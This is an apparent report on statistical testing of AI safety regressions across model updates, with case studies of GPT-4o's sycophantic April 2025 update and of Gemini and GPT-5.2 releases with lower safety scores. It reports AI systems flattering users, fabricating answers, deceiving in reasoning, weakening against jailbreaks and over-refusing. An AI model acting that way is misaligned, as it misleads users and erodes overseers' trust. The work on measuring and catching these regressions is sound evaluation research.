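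A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain how medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The researchers first set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. They then assume that the new treatment is worse by more than this margin unless the trial provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. In practice, the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss must lie below the margin.

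With a margin of 1 point, the new chatbot fails because its interval reaches 2.2 points. It also fails the 250-prompt test, and by more, so using fewer prompts no longer helps a model pass. But a good model can also fail for lack of data. If the new version were exactly as robust as the old one, with the same share of flips, it would pass a 1,000-prompt test slightly less than half the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 2,200 prompts.

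Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how the choice of rule affects releases. In one illustration, the test is noisy and an update's true loss is four times the tolerance. A rule that releases any update without detected harm would release this one 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority rule would release it about 0.08% of the time. If an update fails, their procedure keeps the old model in service. In their trials on a public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because the tests were too small to certify a new one.

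How much a non-inferiority pass means depends on the margin. With a margin of 2.5 points, the new model in the example would pass, even though the same interval shows that it is significantly worse. Schumi and Wittes point out that a treatment can be both "non-inferior" and inferior, because "non-inferior" means only that the loss is within the margin. When failures are rare, a small margin in points can also allow a large relative increase. If the base rate is 2%, a 1-point margin allows failures to increase by half.

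Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it has fewer side effects, and a developer might accept slightly weaker refusals if the new model declines far fewer harmless requests. Without such a benefit, there is little reason to allow any loss. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that many had no clear benefit to justify the loss of effectiveness they allowed, especially trials comparing stents or heart valves from different manufacturers.

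The size of the test can also determine the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, set a margin of 2 points in advance and explains that this is the smallest its paired comparisons could demonstrate. It advises using a smaller margin where errors do more harm. For serious misuse, the developer should first decide how much loss is acceptable, then collect enough prompts to test for it.

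Careless testing makes non-inferiority easier to show, because most mistakes make the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients end up on the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Something similar would happen if a server sent a tenth of the new model's test prompts to the old model. A judge that recognised only half of the harmful answers would reduce the measured rise from 1.2 points to about 0.6.

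The result also holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice. On the questions about taking resources, the two models were indistinguishable when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Testing more prompts in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have made the estimate more precise without revealing this difference.

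### Many categories at once

Safety suites usually cover many kinds of harm. If a developer tests 40 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The developer should therefore expect at least one significant category even when the model is unchanged.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.125%. Holm's correction is slightly less strict and works through the p-values from smallest to largest. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) has an example similar to the jailbreak one. One of its four comparisons of models that sorted 546 patients' descriptions by medical specialty had a paired p-value of 0.035, but Holm's correction raised it to 0.104, which was no longer significant.

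Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real regressions harder to detect. If the 1,000 jailbreak prompts fall into 40 categories of 25, at least 11 of the 25 prompts in a category would have to flip, all in the same direction, to meet the Bonferroni threshold. That is too many to wait for in a category such as biological weapons. A better approach is to name the few most serious categories in advance, give each a large set of prompts, and treat an apparent regression in any other category as a reason to run fresh prompts.

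Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining test results into one verdict. Pooling all the flips works best when a loss is spread across many tests, while using the largest standardised drop is better when only one test is affected. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, does reasonably well in both cases. A safety team should worry more about a loss concentrated in one test, the kind that Kaplan's pooled score missed in a preliminary run.

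Zhang and colleagues show that a non-inferiority rule needs no correction for multiple tests if a version must pass in every category to be released. Each test can stay at the ordinary 5% level, because a harmful version would still have to pass the test in the category where it is harmful. A rule that blocks a release only when it detects harm becomes weaker with more categories, because the correction makes harm harder to detect in each one. They simulated a version whose loss in one category was just over the tolerance. The harm-detection rule released it 92.7% of the time when only that category was tested, and 99.7% of the time with 32 categories. The non-inferiority rule released it in fewer than 3% of trials in both cases, but it also rejects good versions more often. If a good version had a 90% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, it would pass them all only about 1.5%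 of the time.

Developers also produce many candidate versions during training, and testing them on the same prompts until one passes creates the same problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated searches through 100 harmful candidates. Without a correction for the number of candidates, 97.5% of searches ended with one being released. With the correction, 3.0% did. They advise choosing the candidate on one set of data and certifying it on another.

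### Rare failures and repeated attempts

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test. If a model fails none of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

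Comparing two low rates is harder still. If the old model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the new one fails three times, the rate has tripled, but the exact paired test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six changed results, even if all of them change in the same direction.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows how large a sample is needed to search for failures that nobody has seen before. Its plan uses about 700,000 sampled conversations to rule out new types of failure that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. A type that common would appear about 20 times in the sample, and the plan assumes that reviewers would find any type that appeared at least 10 times. The bound would not hold if they missed some.

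Such rates matter because attackers can keep trying. If the old model fails on 0.1% of independent attempts and the new one on 0.3%, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, grows quickly for both:

| Attempts | Old model (0.1% each) | New model (0.3% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |

Independence is a strong assumption. An average of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in 1,000 tries, or that one prompt in 1,000 always works and the others never do. Repeating a single prompt would eventually work in the first case but usually not in the second, where an attacker would have to vary the prompts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may succeed sooner than the table implies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates a separate probability of the bad behaviour for each test query, instead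 of one average rate, and then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries. This can forecast the risk in deployments too large to test, provided the test queries resemble what users will send later.

### Slow decline over many releases

Even a well-run non-inferiority test can allow a large cumulative loss if each release is compared only with the previous one. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and each of ten successive releases fails 0.8 points more often than the one before. With tens of thousands of prompts, the developer could measure each loss precisely enough for every release to pass, even though the failure rate would rise by 8 points in total.

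| Release | Failure rate | Loss against predecessor | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.8 points | 8.0 points |

None of the ten tests contains a statistical error, yet the failure rate is five times what it was. The second release would already have failed if it had been compared with the original model using the same margin.

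Medical researchers call this biocreep. In Schumi and Wittes's example, drug A beats a placebo, drug B proves non-inferior to A, and drug C proves non-inferior to B. If the margins were too wide, C may be no better than the placebo. The review of heart trials raises the same concern about stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation, a situation very similar to that of AI models.

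How often this happens in medicine is less certain. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 trials and simulated how well they would screen out worse treatments. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one. That figure depends on their assumption that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse. If half were worse, the average chance fell to 36%. No one has made a comparable estimate for language models, and the share of updates that weaken a safeguard may be quite different from the share of new treatments that are worse.

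*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) is the closest study to AI updates. It simulated a diagnostic program with two scores, the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy ones it clears, and a margin of 5 points on each. Every update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but after every two updates both scores were 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both decline steadily. In the same way, a chatbot could get worse at both resisting jailbreaks and avoiding needless refusals if its developer alternately traded one for the other.

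Comparing updates only with the original version can allow large drops in performance, because a version can lose most of what its predecessors gained and still match the first one. This happened under the fixed-baseline policy in another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. They propose requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version, with limits on the errors that build up over repeated tests. This kept biocreep under control, but the looser policy of testing against the last version had the best average performance in the simulation with alternating updates. Stricter rules can also delay good updates.

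A developer of language models could get most of the protection from two comparisons, one with the predecessor and one with a fixed reference version. The margin against the reference has to cover the total loss since the reference version, and shouldn't reset with each release. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, similarly recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled results for the comparator drug. The developer can make a release the new reference if it is clearly better, but never if it is merely non-inferior.

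The developer also needs to keep the reference model's weights and run that model on the same new prompts as the latest version, because jailbreak methods change constantly. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the earlier protections against biocreep hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A stored score of 2% from two years ago would reveal little about how the reference model handles a new set of prompts. Outside testers usually can't rerun a commercial model once the provider has withdrawn it.

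## GPT-4o in April 2025: a regression the tests did not cover

These statistics are useful only if the suite measures the property the new version has lost. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so there was no old score to compare with a new one. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the mistake, a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a fuller post-mortem titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025.

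### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. For each update, OpenAI repeats the later stages of training, usually combining many small changes that it has tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise.

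The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Complaints started immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

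By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick, partial fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A sycophancy test that compared the April update only with its predecessor would therefore have missed the part of the decline that occurred by March.

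### How approval can outweigh a check on flattery

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training and sets how much each one counts. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened the influence of its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Suppose a user presents a weak business plan, and the total score of a reply is

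total = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user approval

where *w* is the weight on approval. With invented scores for two possible replies:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal always scores the candid reply higher, but once *w* passes one third, training favours the flattering one. Two changes that each gave a weight of 0.2 to a signal that rewards agreement would look harmless when tested separately but would reverse the ranking when combined. OpenAI suspects this kind of interaction, since each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself. Testing each change separately therefore can't replace testing the finished model.

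User approval is still useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users rate a response before they know how its advice turns out. OpenAI attributed the regression to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Research gives this explanation some support. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a model during training against a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The model increasingly praised work that users said they liked and changed its answers to fit their beliefs, but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated their mistakes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), however, measured several model families after each stage of training and found that social sycophancy, such as excessive validation, generally rose most during supervised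 training.

OpenAI repeats that supervised stage for each update, and its post-mortems report no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The signal probably contributed to the April regression, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### What OpenAI knew before release

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence when it decided to release the update:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result | Effect on the decision |
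|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Supported release |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the update | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations with the model | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off | Overruled |
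| Safety tests | Mainly malicious use, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | No obstacle reported | Did not block release |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update and then used the same kind of data to judge it. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, add that users of the new version were more likely to return daily, but flattery could increase daily returns too.

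Accounts differ over what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI's account is right, the company lacked a measurement that could have confirmed the testers' vague unease, but if the employees are right, it had already identified the problem and gave more weight to its metrics.

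On either account, sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

A regression suite detects only the losses it tests for. Someone at OpenAI had already thought of the loss that occurred in April, but the release suite had no test for it. Even a test might not have stopped the update, because OpenAI used its existing tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

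### Whether sycophancy became a standing test

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good post-mortem of a software outage. Such post-mortems usually end with a new test, and OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence came from indirect measures or testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It would release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback, and would publish known limitations even for small updates.

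The first sycophancy scores appeared in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early user trials, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This targets the fault directly but makes the test less independent, because a model can learn the grader's quirks as well as the intended behaviour. The card doesn't specify whether a different grader produced the user-trial figures. Neither the card nor the post-mortems include a score for the withdrawn version, so the size of the April regression remains unknown.

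Later safety reports concentrated on two related problems, emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) and mental health (conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania). The table shows the scores for ChatGPT's fast models, with a dash where OpenAI's safety tests for that version include no score. The October figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures come from its December card.

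| Version | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Emotional reliance (higher is better) | Mental health (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version in August 2025 | 0.145 | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.052 | 0.507 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | – | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | 0.883 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | 0.938 | 0.995 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score either. The company may still run the test privately, but outsiders can't tell from these reports whether flattery has returned. For example, one review of GPT-5.1 Instant is titled *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, where "glazes" is slang for "flatters," but its readers had no published score to compare with August's. The newer tests for emotional dependence and delusion don't fill the gap, because a model can praise a soggy cereal cafe without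 involving either.

As in April, OpenAI released a model with a large weakness that its tests did not measure. The August scores for emotional reliance and mental health come from tests that did not exist when OpenAI released that version of GPT-5, so the company ran them retrospectively. Like the rest of OpenAI's main benchmark, these tests use cases chosen for their difficulty, so the low scores don't show that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

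Another gap was in testing long conversations. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges. Its standard tests judged only the last reply in a fixed dialogue. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated conversations that adapt to the model's answers, and it scored every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model's results in these simulations were largely comparable to GPT-5.3's, with no statistically significant decline on emotional reliance. By then OpenAI was also using the exact paired McNemar test to mark significant changes in its main safety benchmark.

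### Whether testers and staged release can cover the gaps

Developers can't write tests for every possible fault in advance, so they might reasonably rely on experienced testers and a gradual release to find the rest. The April release supports this, because the testers noticed something that the offline evaluations and the user trial had both missed. OpenAI now says it should have listened to them more closely.

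Their impressions are hard to act on, though. From a comment that a model seems "slightly off", a developer can't tell how often the behaviour occurs or whether the previous version did the same, and a company that stopped every update on such grounds would release very little. Testers may also miss problems that develop over weeks of use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and a tester with a fresh account would not see this. Testers' complaints are more useful if the developer follows them up with a quick experiment, because a clear difference between versions is much harder to overrule than a feeling. In April, OpenAI could have written a few hundred requests for feedback on weak plans, run both versions on them and asked people to rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

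Staged release failed in April because the trial measured user approval. OpenAI's later trials were more informative because they used better measures, as with the sycophancy figures for GPT-5. For GPT-5.2's reasoning model, OpenAI ran automated monitors over the reasoning in trial traffic and found deception 1.6% of the time. But the trials could measure sycophancy and deception only after someone had defined them, so staged release has the same limit as the test suite.

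Rare harms are also hard to detect in trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that small trials give wide error bars for sensitive conversations because bad responses are uncommon. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users on each version, about seven users of the old version would show such signs. If the new version increased that number by half, to ten or eleven, the difference could easily be due to chance.

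The full public release exposed the April update's flattery within two days, because it was blatant and many users disliked it. GG, the milder version, had been in use for about a month without being withdrawn, although Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Public complaints are therefore a poor way to detect a change that is gradual or that the users it harms enjoy.

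Deployment simulation tests a new model by replaying old conversations on it, which avoids exposing users to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot of this method as a check for regressions, but the automated labels again cover only behaviours that somebody has defined. A separate team can at least choose different behaviours to test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) examined sycophancy, among other behaviours, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Outside testers would need access before release to stop an update like April's.

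## Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 Instant: released with lower safety scores

OpenAI had no score for flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. That same month, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, although its automated tests showed that the model violated Google's safety policies more often than its predecessor did. In December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant with lower scores than GPT-5.1 Instant on hate, harassment and resistance to jailbreaks. Both companies published the lower scores, so outsiders can examine their reasons for accepting them.

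### What Google's tests counted

In Google's text-to-text test, the model answers written prompts and an automated system counts the answers that violate Google's safety policies. The image-to-text test does the same for prompts that include an image. The policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google publishes one figure for all six categories combined.

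Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) confirms the figures in press reports. The preview's violation rate was higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, by 4.1 percentage points for text and 9.6 points for images. Both increases were larger for the finished version, which Google released in June.

| Change from Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points | Preview, April 2025 | Finished version, June 2025 |
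|---|---|---|
| Violations, text (lower is better) | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, images (lower is better) | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Violations, several languages (lower is better) | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions safely (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google's April result, an increase of 4.1 percentage points in the violation rate, is easy to misread as a relative increase. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), describes it as 4.1% more unsafe text. If the old violation rate had been 10%, a relative increase of 4.1% would have raised it to 10.4%, whereas an increase of 4.1 points would have raised it to 14.1%.

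Google doesn't publish the old rate, so an increase of 8.7 points could mean going from 1% to 9.7%, almost ten times as many violations, or from 40% to 48.7%, about a fifth more.

### False positives and obedience

Google gave two explanations for the increase. One was that the automated system made mistakes. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The latter were mostly responses to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work such as historical fiction.

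False positives can raise a model's measured violation rate even if none of its answers are harmful. Suppose testers send 1,000 borderline but harmless requests to two versions of a model. The old version answers 200, the new one answers 500, and both refuse the rest. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers and never flags a refusal, the measured violation rate rises from 2% to 5%. This fits Google's account that the model had become more willing to answer.

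But false positives can explain the increase only if the judge makes more of them on the new version. If it wrongly flagged the same share of harmless responses from both versions, the measured gap between them would shrink. Google would need to count false positives for both versions to show that they caused the increase, and it gives no count for either. It also groups false positives with mild violations, which are real failures. Because the staff reviewed flagged content, they would not have found harmful answers that the judge had missed.

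A separate set of tests by evaluators outside the development team gives Google better support. The evaluators keep their prompts from the developers, so the developers can't tune the model to them. They found Gemini 2.5 Flash "similar" to its predecessor on Google's content policies, including child safety. This makes a large hidden decline less likely, but without the number of prompts or a margin, readers can't tell how large a difference would still count as similar.

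Google also attributes the lower scores to the model following instructions more closely. It trained Gemini 2.5 to answer as accurately as possible and says newer models engage with prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an article on the site AiNews, describes this as a growing tension between following instructions and enforcing policy.

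Better instruction following doesn't explain the change between April and June very well. The April preview gained 30.1 points on instruction following and lost 4.1 on text safety. The finished version in June gained only 3.4 more points on instruction following but lost another 4.6 on text safety. The two scales measure different things, and Google may not have rerun the April tests for the June card. Still, if better instruction following were the whole cause, the second safety loss should have come with a larger gain.

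OpenAI has tested this mechanism more directly on GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning model released alongside GPT-5.2 Instant. It asked the model questions about charts but removed the charts. Some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to point out that the chart was missing. With strict rules, the rate of made-up answers rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With lenient rules, it rose from 34.1% to 54%. Stricter obedience therefore explains much of the increase under strict rules, but the rate also rose by about 20 points when the model was free to object.

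### The same measures in later Gemini models

Google has continued to publish the comparison. The table follows the Flash line through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and the cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). By November 2025 Google had replaced the instruction-following score with one for unjustified refusals of borderline prompts. Each figure is the change in percentage points from the version in the row above, or from Gemini 2.0 Flash in the first row. Lower figures are better.

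| Version | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | – |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

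Adding up the text column suggests that Google has reversed most of the 2025 loss, leaving violations about 1 point above Gemini 2.0 Flash. The image column adds up to 10.6 points above it. Both totals are rough, because Google revises its tests between cards and warns that results are not directly comparable across them. The image total is especially doubtful, because a score that doesn't change for four releases often means that violations are close to zero, and a rate that low can't be 10.6 points above another. Google may have changed the image test between releases.

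Most recently, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost all of the gain that 3.6 Flash had made in languages other than English, while its text and image scores hardly changed. Google calls this a slight regression, but at 5.4 points it is larger than the text increase that made the news in April 2025.

Google also repeats, almost word for word in all of these later cards, its explanation that losses are overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This includes the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, where no safety score got worse. "Losses" may refer to individual failed prompts, which every model has. In that case the explanation could be true of each model, but it doesn't explain why one version failed more often than the last.

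Unjustified refusals have risen in four successive releases, by 3 points in total, and Google described them as low each time. These small changes accumulate as in biocreep, except that the model is becoming less helpful instead of less safe.

Google's larger Pro models also improved on some safety measures and worsened on others. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), text violations fell by 10.4 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while image violations rose by 3.1 and unjustified refusals by 3.7. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the new model "outperforms" the old one on safety, but no score changed by more than a third of a point, and text and multilingual violations each rose by about 0.1 points. Differences this small are probably noise, and the card gives no error bars.

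### GPT-5.2 Instant, category by category

OpenAI publishes actual scores for each category of harm from its benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations. Each score is the share of responses that contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. The last column shows how the Thinking model's scores changed on the same tests.

| Category (higher is better) | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Change, in points | Change for Thinking, in points |
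|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | −9.5 | +9.9 |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | −6.6 | +11.0 |
| Illicit activity | 0.853 | 0.827 | −2.6 | +9.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.957 | 0.935 | −2.2 | +3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.938 | −0.7 | +17.0 |
| Personal data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Violence | 0.938 | 0.946 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Sexual content | 0.917 | 0.927 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
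| Extremism | 0.989 | 1.000 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.938 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | +11.2 | +23.1 |

With GPT-5.2 Instant, the share of unsafe responses to hate prompts almost doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%, and the share for harassment prompts rose from 16.4% to 23.0%. OpenAI doesn't explain either increase and describes the GPT-5.2 models as generally on par with or better than their predecessors. That description fits the Thinking model, which didn't get worse in any category, but Instant got worse in five categories and improved in five.

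On OpenAI's set of known jailbreaks, which excludes those that all its models withstood, the share of safe responses fell from 0.976 with GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 with GPT-5.2 Instant. Unsafe responses rose about fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity, which OpenAI promised to look into for future updates. The October version of GPT-5 Instant had scored 0.850, so GPT-5.2 Instant lost most of the improvement made by GPT-5.1 Instant.

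OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 with lower scores than its predecessor. It acknowledges that GPT-5.1 did worse on mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 Instant scored 4.3 and 3.1 points lower than the October version of GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Instant improved on mental health, but its emotional reliance score fell again, to 0.938, although OpenAI says that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" on both.

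Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but in a rough unpaired calculation, the drop in the hate score would be statistically significant at the 5% level with about 110 prompts, or about 230 after a Bonferroni correction for 11 categories. Without the correction, the drop for harassment would need about 280 prompts, and the drop for sexual content involving minors about 800. At least one category may be very small, because the Thinking models' personal-data scores of 0.931 and 0.966 would fit 27 and 28 safe responses out of 29.

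The Thinking model's gains make it less likely that Instant's hate and harassment scores fell because OpenAI relaxed its policy on such content or because the grader became stricter. Either change would probably have lowered the Thinking model's scores too. The grader might still have made errors specific to Instant's writing style, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it did.

### The case for accepting a loss

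A refusal policy that is too strict also does harm. A novelist may need bigoted dialogue for a character, and a person describing abuse they suffered may need a reply instead of a warning. If a new version helps many such people and produces a few more unpleasant passages for others, a developer can reasonably prefer it. Google makes roughly this argument for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model's large gain in instruction following partly supports it.

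Google's later models show that a developer can sometimes reduce both unjustified refusals and violations. Gemini 3 Flash cut unjustified refusals by 10.4 points and text violations by 3.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports even larger gains over the previous Flash-Lite model, with image violations down 21.7 points and unjustified refusals down 14.41. Al Hasan and Biswas had also found almost no correlation between the two kinds of error across 21 models. A defender of the 2025 release could answer that Gemini 3 Flash arrived six months after the finished 2.5 Flash, and that users shouldn't have had to put up with a preachy model in the meantime. That is a good argument for accepting a temporary loss, though it would be stronger if Google had said in 2025 that it regarded the loss as temporary.

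The argument hardly applies to GPT-5.2 Instant, because OpenAI shows no comparable benefit. OpenAI reports that the model refuses fewer requests for mature sexual content, but treats this as a problem to mitigate. It gives no over-refusal score for hate or harassment, and Instant scored about the same as before on health questions. The model improved at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as emails. Its score on one test rose from 0.575 to 0.997, but OpenAI drew that test from the same data as the training examples, and the card gives no evidence that weaker refusals contributed to the improvement.

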